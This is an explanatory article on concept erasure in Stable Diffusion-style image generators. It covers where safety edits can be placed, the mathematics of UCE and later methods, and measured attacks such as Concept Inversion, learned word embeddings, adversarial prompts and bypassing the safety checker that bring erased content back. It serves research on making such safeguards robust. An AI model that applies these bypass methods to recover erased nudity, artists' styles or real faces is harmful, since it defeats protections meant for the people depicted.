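# How the Location of an Edit in a Text-to-Image Model Affects How Easily It Is Bypassed

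## Where a text-to-image model can be edited

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. It is needed because developers train these models on web images with little filtering, so the models can reproduce artists' styles, real people's faces, and sexual or violent material. Retraining on a cleaned collection is expensive, and editing the finished model costs less. Researchers have proposed many such edits since 2023. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by the part of the model they change: the component that reads the prompt, the connection between text and image, or the network that makes the image.

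People bypass many of these edits by rewording the prompt, replacing a word with a learned vector, starting from an existing picture, or training the model a little further. Which of these methods work depends at least partly on where the developer made the change. This is easiest to see by following one prompt, "a photo of a church", through Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model released in August 2022 that much of the research on erasure still uses.

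### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. The text encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, a notebook that accompanied the release, lists 123 million parameters for the text encoder and 860 million for the denoiser.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, here one for each of the five words, adds start and end markers, and pads the list to 77 entries. The encoder then looks up each token in a table of 49,408 word embeddings. *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook from Calvin University, shows that each embedding is a list of 768 numbers, to which the software adds, element by element, another 768 that encode the token's position. The encoder's transformer layers turn these 77 vectors into 77 new ones, each computed only from the vectors at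 its own and earlier positions. The padding vectors after "church" can therefore carry information about the word, so the denoiser may receive it through most of the 77 vectors, not just the word's own.

Image generation starts from random noise in a compressed space. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) describes how the denoiser, a U-Net, takes in a noisy 4 × 64 × 64 grid of numbers and the text vectors, then predicts the noise in the grid. A scheduler uses the prediction to remove part of the noise, and both steps repeat about 50 times. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the clean grid, called a latent, into a 512 × 512 pixel picture, which contains 48 times as many numbers.

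The denoiser acquires this ability by practising on captioned images to which the developers have added noise. The training loss, from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its caption, $c$ is the text encoder's output for that caption, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The step number $t$ sets the amount of noise, $z_t$ is the image's latent with that much noise mixed in, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over images, noise and steps. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and denoiser together, but CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* records that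 the encoder was kept fixed for Stable Diffusion. Whatever Stable Diffusion learned about drawing churches is therefore in the denoiser. The encoder supplies vectors that the denoiser learned to associate with churches.

Text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Take one location $i$ in the image, with features $h_i$, and one text vector $c_j$. The layer computes a query $q_i=W_q h_i$ from the image, and a key $k_j=W_k c_j$ and a value $v_j=W_v c_j$ from the text. Its output at that location is

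$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $l$ runs over all 77 text positions. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Where a steeple is forming, the query may match the key for "church" closely, and the value for "church" then dominates what the layer adds at that spot. The key decides where a word has influence, and the value decides what it contributes.

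The cross-attention projections, $W_k$ and $W_v$, are a small part of the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture, they contain 19 million parameters, or about 2% of the denoiser (Novello and Tonello, 2026, *Empty SPACE*). In the larger model SDXL, they contain 340 million. Most of the denoiser's other layers process only the image. Convolutions combine neighbouring locations, and self-attention relates distant ones.

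One more formula governs sampling. In classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the denoiser makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

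(The notation omits the step number $t$.) At a guidance scale of $s=1$, the empty-prompt prediction cancels out. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a strength $w=s-1$. The developers of version 1.4 dropped the caption from 10% of training examples to make the empty-prompt prediction usable. As a result, the denoiser can also make pictures without a text prompt, and an edit to the text route leaves that ability largely unchanged.

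### Places for an intervention

A developer can step in at seven points on this chain.

| Place | What the intervention changes | What can reach the picture without passing through it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The images and captions the model learns from | Anything the model learns later |
| Prompt filter | Which texts reach the model | Inserted vectors, images, starting noise |
| Text encoder | The vectors $c$ computed from the prompt | Vectors inserted after the encoder, images, starting noise |
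| Cross-attention projections | The keys and values computed from $c$ | Images, starting noise |
| Other denoiser weights | How the denoiser predicts noise | Nothing, while the weights stay as they are |
| Guidance | How the sampler combines the predictions | Nothing, while the sampler applies it |
| Output filter | Which finished pictures the user receives | Nothing, while the filter runs |

An edit affects only the inputs that pass through the edited part of the model, so an input that enters at a later point bypasses it. Every prompt goes through the text encoder, so an edit there can act on any prompt, whatever its wording, but it can't affect a church supplied as an image. Edits to the body of the denoiser cover more entry points, because every latent goes through those layers at every step. But the same layers also generate every other subject, which probably makes it harder to edit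 one without affecting the rest. Encoder edits are lighter, and Xie and colleagues note that they often work in other models with the same encoder.

A prompt can pass through edited weights without being blocked. A developer may train the change on the word "church" and leave "a stone building with a steeple and a bell" working as before, although both prompts run through the same weights. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that much erasure is a kind of input filtering, in which the edited model blocks the familiar wording but keeps the concept. An edit's location limits which prompts it can affect, but how many of those it does affect depends on how the developer trained it.

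*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a prompt filter that converts each prompt into an embedding and rejects the prompt if its distance to the embedding of any prompt on a forbidden list is below a threshold. A low threshold lets paraphrases of forbidden prompts through, but raising it makes the filter reject harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a town hall.

Guidance offers a way to suppress a concept without touching any weights. The simplest is a negative prompt: the user or developer puts "church" in place of the empty prompt $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula, so that each step moves away from churches. Safe Latent Diffusion, from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, for a text $S$ that names the unwanted concept:

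$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

The vectors $c_S$ encode the text $S$, and $\mu$ is a separate weight for each number in the latent. The weight is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unwanted concept's by at least a threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap. A negative prompt shifts the whole latent instead. Schramowski and colleagues also delay the correction until after the first steps to preserve the composition, and add a momentum term that strengthens it where its direction stays the same from step to step.

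On plain prompts, these methods suppress a concept less than edits to the weights do. Pham and colleagues prompted for churches and checked the pictures with an image classifier. It recognised a church in 79.6% of pictures from the unedited model, 25.4% with a negative prompt, 20.6% with Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength, and 0.8% with Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains denoiser weights. The methods also differ in strength and design, so the gap cannot be attributed to location alone.

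More recent work applies guidance at other points on the chain. During sampling, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates the final picture from the half-finished one, scores that estimate for safety, and uses the score to adjust the text vectors. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead regulates attention in newer models whose denoiser is a transformer.

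Output filters check the finished image, so they apply however the model produced it. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares an embedding of the image with a fixed, deliberately hidden list of concepts and returns a black image if one matches, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. The checker and guidance are both separate components, so anyone with the model files can run the model without either safeguard. Novello and Tonello give this as a reason to edit the weights. Schramowski and colleagues found in 2022 that the website lexica.art returned images that the checker would have withheld.

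The training data is at the other end of the chain. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on image collections with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them adversarial. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. With no unsafe training images, the figure was still 16.6%, and it fell only to 13.6% when they discarded every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged. Replacing the text encoder with a safety-trained version of CLIP lowered it to 9.6%. Removing the "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's output did not help (15.6% before, 16.8% after), so Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe outputs to the denoiser's ability to combine what it has learned.

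Broad categories such as violence are easy to recreate through that kind of recombination, but a narrow concept may be easier to keep out. Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. They found that a learned embedding was much worse at producing that digit in the model that had never seen it.

### Four attackers

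The first attacker can only enter text. They can reword the request by hand or use a program to search for an adversarial prompt, which is text that makes the model produce the erased concept anyway. The text passes through the whole chain, so every safeguard can take effect.

An attacker who inserts embeddings usually needs to run the model on their own machine. The common method, textual inversion, learns a new word embedding from a few example pictures without changing the model's weights. The learned vector replaces a row of the embedding table, so it bypasses a prompt filter and any edit to the table but still passes through the text encoder's transformer layers. Only a vector inserted directly into $c$ avoids the encoder.

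An attacker who can supply pictures or starting noise can use ordinary image-editing methods. In the Calvin University notebook, the software adds noise to a photograph of a macaw, skips the first 10 of 50 generation steps, and runs the rest with a prompt for a dancer. Some of the bird's colours and structure survive in the new picture. An attacker could supply a photograph of a church in the same way, with a prompt that never mentions a church. Latent inversion runs generation backwards from a picture to find a starting noise that reproduces it.

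Finally, someone with the model files can change the weights, for instance by training the erased model on pictures of churches until it draws them again. Pham and colleagues excluded this attacker from their tests because they considered the attack trivial. Later training can also bring back unwanted content by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on only safe pictures, its share of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points.

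Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the erased model's own weights, and a black-box attack uses only its outputs or a similar model. For example, *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests embeddings learned on the erased model and embeddings transferred to it from the unedited original.

### Measuring an edit

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the picture. A lower rate means a more robust edit. Weng and colleagues use an object detector and call their version the concept reproduction rate, while Pham and colleagues report a classifier's accuracy.

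An attack's success rate means little without the unedited model's rate for comparison. In the test by Pham and colleagues, the unedited rate for churches was 79.6%, so an attack that scores about 80% has recovered the concept completely. For cassette players it was 6.4%, because the classifier rarely recognised the ones that Stable Diffusion generated. A 6% success rate for cassette players could therefore mean that the edit failed completely, even though it would look robust.

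An edit that ruined the model would also stop it drawing churches, so researchers measure quality as well. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a feature vector, and the measure compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets:

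$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. Friedrich and colleagues follow common practice and compute the score from 30,000 pictures with everyday captions. Because the score averages over so many subjects, it will barely change if the model loses a single neighbouring concept, such as chapels.

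CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, usually multiplied by 100. A good edit lowers the score for the erased concept and keeps it high for everything the model should still draw. The useful range is narrow. In Novello and Tonello's tests, the unedited SDXL scored 33.81 on prompts for Van Gogh's style, and their strongest edit lowered this only to 30.00. The same edit lowered the score for Picasso's style, which it was meant to preserve, from 34.06 to 27.85.

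## Rewriting the cross-attention projections with Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the cross-attention projections, $W_k$ and $W_v$. A formula gives the new matrices directly, so UCE needs no training or images. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) builds the method on earlier formulas for editing image generators and for changing facts in language models.

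To erase churches, a developer first chooses a harmless anchor concept to replace them, such as "building". UCE then changes $W_k$ and $W_v$ in every cross-attention layer so that the text vector for "church" produces the key and value that "building" produced before. The text encoder still turns "church" into the same vector, and the other denoiser layers keep their weights. For an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues used "art" as the anchor, and for nudity they used an empty prompt. When a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the anchor's last token.

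### The formula

The developer supplies two lists. The erase list $E$ pairs each unwanted concept $c_i$ with an anchor $c_i^*$, and the preserve list $P$ contains concepts $c_j$ whose outputs should stay the same. For each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$, UCE finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

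The first sum measures how far each erased concept's new output is from its anchor's old output. The second measures how far the preserved outputs have moved. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{E}(Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*)\,c_i^\top+\sum_{P}(Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j)\,c_j^\top=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side gives

$$W\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^\top+\sum_P c_jc_j^\top\Big)=W_{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_P c_jc_j^\top\Big)$$

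Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the left-hand bracket then gives $W$ in one step. That inverse exists only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the text space, which short lists cannot do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term for each of the 768 coordinate axes. With a weight of $\lambda$, these terms add $\lambda I$ to both brackets, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and this has the same effect as penalising any change to the matrix. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the solution in a form that, apart from an extra weight on the preserve list, amounts to

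$$W=W_{\text{old}}M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^\top+\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on text vectors, so it is the same for the key and value projections in every layer. A UCE edit is therefore equivalent to multiplying every text vector by $M$ before it reaches the original projections.

The preserve list matters because the vectors of related concepts overlap. Suppose the text space had only two dimensions, with "church" at (1, 0), "chapel" at (0.8, 0.6) and $\lambda=0.1$. If the developer edits "church" and preserves nothing, the output for "church" moves 91% of the distance to the anchor's output, and the output for "chapel" moves by 73% of that distance. With "chapel" on the preserve list, the figures become 81% and 14%. A preserved concept can still move because the formula minimises the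 total error.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on this side effect. The paper's own method, Double Projections, allows only changes that have no effect on the preserved vectors. In the two-dimensional example, it would move "church" all the way and "chapel" not at all. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier recognised the erased object in 85.9% of pictures before the edit, 7.8% after UCE and 0.8% after Double Projections. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 6.7 percentage points after UCE and 2.4 after Double Projections. They attribute the remaining damage to the text encoder, which mixes position and context into the vectors the edit was supposed to protect.

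### A small example

A toy matrix shows how an erased output can survive the edit. Let

$$W_{\text{old}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The input for "church" is (1, 0, 0), and its output is (1, 0). The anchor's input, (0, 1, 0), gives (0, 1). A third input, (0, 0, 1), happens to give (1, 0) as well. The developer puts "church" on the erase list and the other two inputs on the preserve list, with $\lambda=0$. The three products $cc^\top$ add up to the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to a sum of desired outputs times inputs:

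$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}(1\;0\;0)+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}(0\;1\;0)+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(0\;0\;1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

"Church" now gives the anchor's output, as intended. But the input (0, 0, 1) still gives (1, 0), which the rest of the denoiser turns into a church.

Without the third input, the result is different. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and again send the first input to the second's value:

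$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Any input $(x, y)$ now gives $(0, x+y)$, so no input can produce $(1, 0)$. The edit has reduced the matrix's rank from 2 to 1. Both edits apply the same rule at the same place, but only the 2 × 3 matrix can still produce the old value from another input.

Even the 2 × 2 result depends on setting $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, the edited matrix has full rank again, and the input (11, −10) gives exactly (1, 0). In a real model, $M$ also usually has an inverse when $\lambda$ is positive, and the vector $M^{-1}c$ then restores all the old keys and values for "church" in every layer at once. This substitute can be much shorter than (11, −10) if the concept and its anchor have similar vectors.

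The toy example leaves out the text encoder, which can produce only some of the possible vectors, and perhaps none near the substitute. The encoder also produces 77 vectors per prompt, which share the denoiser's attention. But an attacker might not need the exact substitute, since a nearby vector could be enough to produce a church. Pham and colleagues attacked UCE models with textual inversion, which uses a learned embedding that passes through the encoder.

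### Why developers edit here

Gong and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for a UCE edit on a single consumer graphics card. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections, and *FADE* (2026) uses the same kind of formula in a video generator.

A narrow edit can also leave other pictures largely intact. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, without a preserve list. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. Erasing churches lowered accuracy on them from 73.8% to 8.4%. When all ten objects were erased together, accuracy on them was 4.0%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02.

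The formula can handle many more concepts at once, provided the preserve list is long. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists and preserved 900 others, FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 artists erased and 500 preserved, it rose to 72.40. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, measured an FID of 77.72 after using UCE to erase 100 artists. They tried to retain only 100 others, which probably explains much of the difference.

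UCE also affects synonyms, but less reliably. Lu and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, such as cats and airplanes, one at a time. After UCE, a classifier still recognised the object in 13.5% of pictures prompted with its name and 23.2% of those prompted with a synonym, compared with 98.6% and 83.6% for the unedited model. Airplanes were much harder to erase. The classifier still recognised them in 40.3% of pictures prompted with the name and 49.8% of those prompted with a synonym.

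### RECE and MACE

RECE, short for Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure, starts with a UCE edit and then looks for vectors that undo it. Gong and colleagues compute the vector $c'$ that minimises

$$\sum_l\lVert W_l^{\text{new}}c'-W_l^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\beta\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

where $l$ runs over all the key and value matrices. This problem also has a formula for its solution. After a single UCE edit, if $\beta=0$ and $M$ has an inverse, the solution is the substitute $M^{-1}c$. RECE sends $c'$ to the anchor as well, then searches again in the newly edited model. The penalty $\beta$ keeps $c'$ short, because erasing a vector found without it noticeably damaged unrelated pictures. In a five-round trial on nudity, the vectors from the first three rounds still produced it and those from the last two did not, so Gong and colleagues settled on three rounds. The whole procedure took 3.4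 seconds. It cost some quality: FID, measured here against the unedited model's own pictures, was 2.82, compared with 1.82 for UCE.

MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure, deals with the traces that a concept leaves in the vectors of other words. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the prompt's end marker, and the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts by using a formula like UCE's to give the words around "church" in "a photo of a church" the keys and values they would have in "a photo of a building". For each concept, it then trains a LoRA module, a pair of small matrices whose product modifies the projection. Training takes 50 steps on eight generated pictures and reduces attention to the concept's tokens in the part of the picture where the object appears. It concentrates on later denoising steps, so that erasing one person named Paul does less harm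 to pictures of other people with that name. A final formula merges the modules. When MACE erased 100 celebrities, a detector's accuracy on them fell from 96.5% to 4.3%, while its accuracy on 100 others fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. The initial formula alone left accuracy on the erased celebrities at 67.8%, so most of the drop came from the training, which takes longer than a UCE edit.

### Sparse edits and bounded edits

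UCE becomes less effective in larger models. When Novello and Tonello used it to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised the style in 86% of pictures. Their own method, SPACE (May 2026), minimises the UCE objective plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the matrix entries. No single formula solves this problem, so SPACE takes up to 1,000 steps. Each step first adjusts the entries to reduce the UCE objective, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. The whole process takes less than two minutes and leaves 80–90% of the entries at zero.

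SPACE lowered recognition of Van Gogh's style to 72%. The same procedure without the penalty produced pictures close to UCE's, so the zeros caused the improvement. However, the penalty applies to every weight, including those that other concepts depend on. Recognition of Picasso's style fell from 100% to 58% with SPACE, compared with 98% with UCE. Stronger penalties removed more nudity but also affected general quality. Juggernaut-XL, a variant of SDXL, produced nudity in 78 test pictures before editing, 55 after UCE, 48 after SPACE with a low penalty, and 19 after SPACE with a high penalty. Kernel Inception Distance, which compares sets of pictures much as FID does, was 0.004 for both UCE and the low penalty but 0.011 for the high penalty.

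Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring (October 2026) limits how far the edit moves a concept. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, train $W_k$ and $W_v$ for 1,000 steps with two main losses:

$$L_{\text{push}}=\max\big(\cos(Wc,W_{\text{old}}c)-m,\,0\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}}=\max\Big(0.4-\frac{\cos(Wc,W_{\text{old}}c^*)}{\cos(W_{\text{old}}c,W_{\text{old}}c^*)},\,0\Big)$$

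Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The push loss is zero when the similarity between the concept's new and old outputs is no higher than $m$, which the developer chooses. The pull loss is zero if the new output keeps at least 40% of its original similarity to the anchor. "Church" therefore doesn't have to become identical to "building", and the weights can change less. Chatthee and colleagues use a ratio because the starting similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.88 among the 50 celebrities they measured. Two further losses protect the anchor's output and the denoiser's prediction for an empty prompt.

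SPACE and Push–Pull change each projection matrix differently, so the new matrices no longer share a single factor $M$. In general, no single vector can then restore all the old keys and values exactly, although one may come close.

Researchers usually test robustness on models edited to remove nudity. The table shows how often attacks brought nudity back after UCE and after three of the newer methods.

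| Newer method | Attack | Success against UCE | Success against newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | Ring-A-Bell prompts (black-box) | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| RECE | UnlearnDiff prompts (white-box) | 79.6% | 65.5% |
| SPACE, medium setting | Ring-A-Bell prompts (black-box) | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| SPACE, medium setting | MMA-Diffusion prompts (prepared in advance) | 61.9% | 14.1% |
| Push–Pull | UnlearnDiff prompts (white-box) | 92% | 83% |
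| Push–Pull | Learned word embedding (white-box) | 79% | 20% |

The figures are comparable only within a row. For example, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against UCE about twice as often in Novello and Tonello's tests as in Gong and colleagues', which used different prompts, a different version of Stable Diffusion and a different detector threshold. Within each row, both edits change the same matrices, so the differences come from how the researchers calculated the new weights. The newer methods help much more against prompts prepared without the edited model's weights than against UnlearnDiff, which uses those weights to search for a prompt.

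Novello and Tonello also ran RECE on their Ring-A-Bell prompts, where it was more robust (17.9%) than SPACE, even at SPACE's strong setting (24.5%). On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, SPACE's medium setting did better than RECE (14.1% against 20.9%).

Push–Pull was robust without making other pictures worse. Chatthee and colleagues measured quality with CMMD, which uses CLIP features to compute the distance between sets of pictures, so lower is better. Push–Pull scored 1.43 and UCE 4.05. STEREO, a method that searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them, cut the success rate of learned embeddings to 4% and of UnlearnDiff to 8%, but its CMMD was 139.47.

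## Recovering erased concepts from seven models with a learned word

The toy matrices for UCE suggested that an edited model might still draw a church if it received some other vector. Pham and colleagues searched for such vectors in real models. In October 2023 they attacked seven erasure methods, all that they knew of for Stable Diffusion, and brought back most of the erased concepts without changing any weights. They called the attack Concept Inversion, though some later papers call it CCE, short for "circumventing concept erasure". It is still a common test, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists it first among the attacks that reactivate erased concepts.

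### Textual inversion

Concept Inversion adapts textual inversion, which began as a way to personalise image generators. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, wanted users to be able to put their own cat or a favourite toy into new pictures. No ordinary word picks out one particular teapot, so they invented a word, written $S_*$, and learned an embedding for it from three to five photographs. The learned embedding $v_*$ is

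$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v))\rVert^2\right]$$

This is the same loss that trained the model, but here $x$ is one of the few example photographs and $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "a photo of $S_*$". The text encoder's output for that sentence, $c(y,v)$, depends on the embedding $v$ that stands for $S_*$. Textual inversion adjusts only $v$, not the weights $\theta$ that the original training adjusted. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $v$ has 768 numbers, and the about 983 million weights in the text encoder and denoiser stay fixed.

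Each step of the search adds noise to a photograph and runs the denoiser with the sentence that contains $S_*$. The software measures the error between the predicted noise and the true noise, then works backwards through the denoiser and the text encoder to find how a small change in each of the 768 numbers in $v$ would affect that error. It then adjusts $v$ to reduce the error. An embedding that steers the denoiser towards a teapot lowers the error because the denoiser can then better separate the teapot from the noise. Gal and colleagues started from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat", and needed about two hours per concept.

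The new word works in ordinary sentences, such as "an oil painting of $S_*$". It can also stand for a style if the example pictures share one. When Gal and colleagues learned two or three embeddings per concept instead of one, the pictures resembled the examples about as closely, but the concept was harder to place in new scenes. A single learned word captured details that written descriptions missed, such as a teapot's colour pattern, but was less reliable for precise shapes.

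### From personalisation to attack

Concept Inversion runs the same search on an erased model, using example pictures of the erased concept. If it finds an embedding that helps the model remove noise from photographs of churches, the prompt "a photo of $S_*$" will probably produce a church, even if "a photo of a church" no longer does.

The attacker has the erased model's weights and knows which erasure method the developer used. The attacker also has a fairly powerful computer and can find example pictures with a search engine, but may not change the weights. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that these white-box assumptions limit the attack's practical use, and they value it mainly for what it reveals about erasure. They used 30 example pictures for each object, 25 for each person and 6 for each style.

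Five of the seven methods change weights. UCE rewrites the cross-attention projections with a formula, and the other four train the model further:

- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trains the denoiser to steer away from the concept when the prompt names it.
- Selective Amnesia, from Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, trains the concept's name on unrelated pictures and penalises changes to weights that matter for other subjects.
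- Forget-Me-Not, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, reduces the attention that the denoiser pays to the concept's tokens.
- Ablating Concepts, from Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the concept's name to produce what an anchor concept produces.

The remaining two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, change only the guidance. In their appendix, Pham and colleagues list which layers they edited. For three methods, the layers depend on the kind of concept.

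| Method | Edited layers for styles | Edited layers for objects | Edited layers for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention | All but cross-attention | All but cross-attention |
| UCE | Key and value projections | Key and value projections | Key and value projections |
| Selective Amnesia | Cross-attention | All but cross-attention | Heng and Soh's own settings |
| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention | All but cross-attention | All but cross-attention |
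| Ablating Concepts | Probably cross-attention | Probably cross-attention | Probably cross-attention |
| Negative prompt | None | None | None |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | None | None | None |

Ablating Concepts has three variants, which train the cross-attention layers, the text embeddings or the whole denoiser. Its entries are uncertain because Pham and colleagues used or adapted the released training scripts without naming the variant. Kumari and colleagues used the cross-attention variant when comparing their methods on objects such as the robot R2D2, and a later implementation in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) also uses it.

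All these edits, except possibly Ablating Concepts, come after the point where a learned word enters the model, so the word passes through the edited weights just as "church" does.

### Results for objects

Pham and colleagues tested ten object classes from Imagenette, a small collection of easily recognisable photographs. They erased each class with each method, then generated 500 pictures with the object's name and 500 with the learned word. Averaged over all methods and objects, an image classifier recognised the object in 9.89% of the pictures generated with the name and 57.94% of those generated with the learned word.

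| Method | All objects, name | All objects, learned word | Church, name | Church, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.9% | – | 79.6% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.8% | 87.4% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 10.0% | 82.2% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 56.2% | 65.6% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 25.4% | 78.4% |
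| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 20.6% | 72.0% |

The overall averages include two methods that don't change the model's weights, so the concept was certainly still in those models. For the five methods that edit weights, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 50.0%.

The learned word for "church" in the ESD model scored higher than the real word in the unedited model. A word fitted to 30 clear photographs may describe a typical church better than "church" does, since captions also use "church" for interiors and ceremonies. The real word's accuracy in the unedited model is therefore not an upper limit on a learned word's score. A fairer baseline would be the accuracy of a word learned on the unedited model, which Pham and colleagues do not report for objects.

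ESD's object models were edited everywhere except in cross-attention, and UCE's only in cross-attention, yet learned words recovered almost the same share of objects from both. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) later found a large difference in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which tested ten objects and three styles. Textual inversion recovered 71.2% from UCE models but 31.8% from the same variant of ESD. The methods' strength also varies with how researchers apply them. In the original ESD paper, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues reported that a classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures after erasure. Their edit removed crosses but left the building. Pham and colleagues, using the suggested settings, measured 0.8%.

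### Where the attack failed

Pham and colleagues' results contain clear failures, although they write that their attacks can "fully" circumvent all seven methods. Against Forget-Me-Not, the learned word recovered no churches, no English springer spaniels and only 0.2% of chain saws. Recovery averaged 44.6% for this method, but was at least 59% for every object except these three and cassette players. Against Selective Amnesia, the word recovered only 2.0% of chain saws and 8.2% of springer spaniels.

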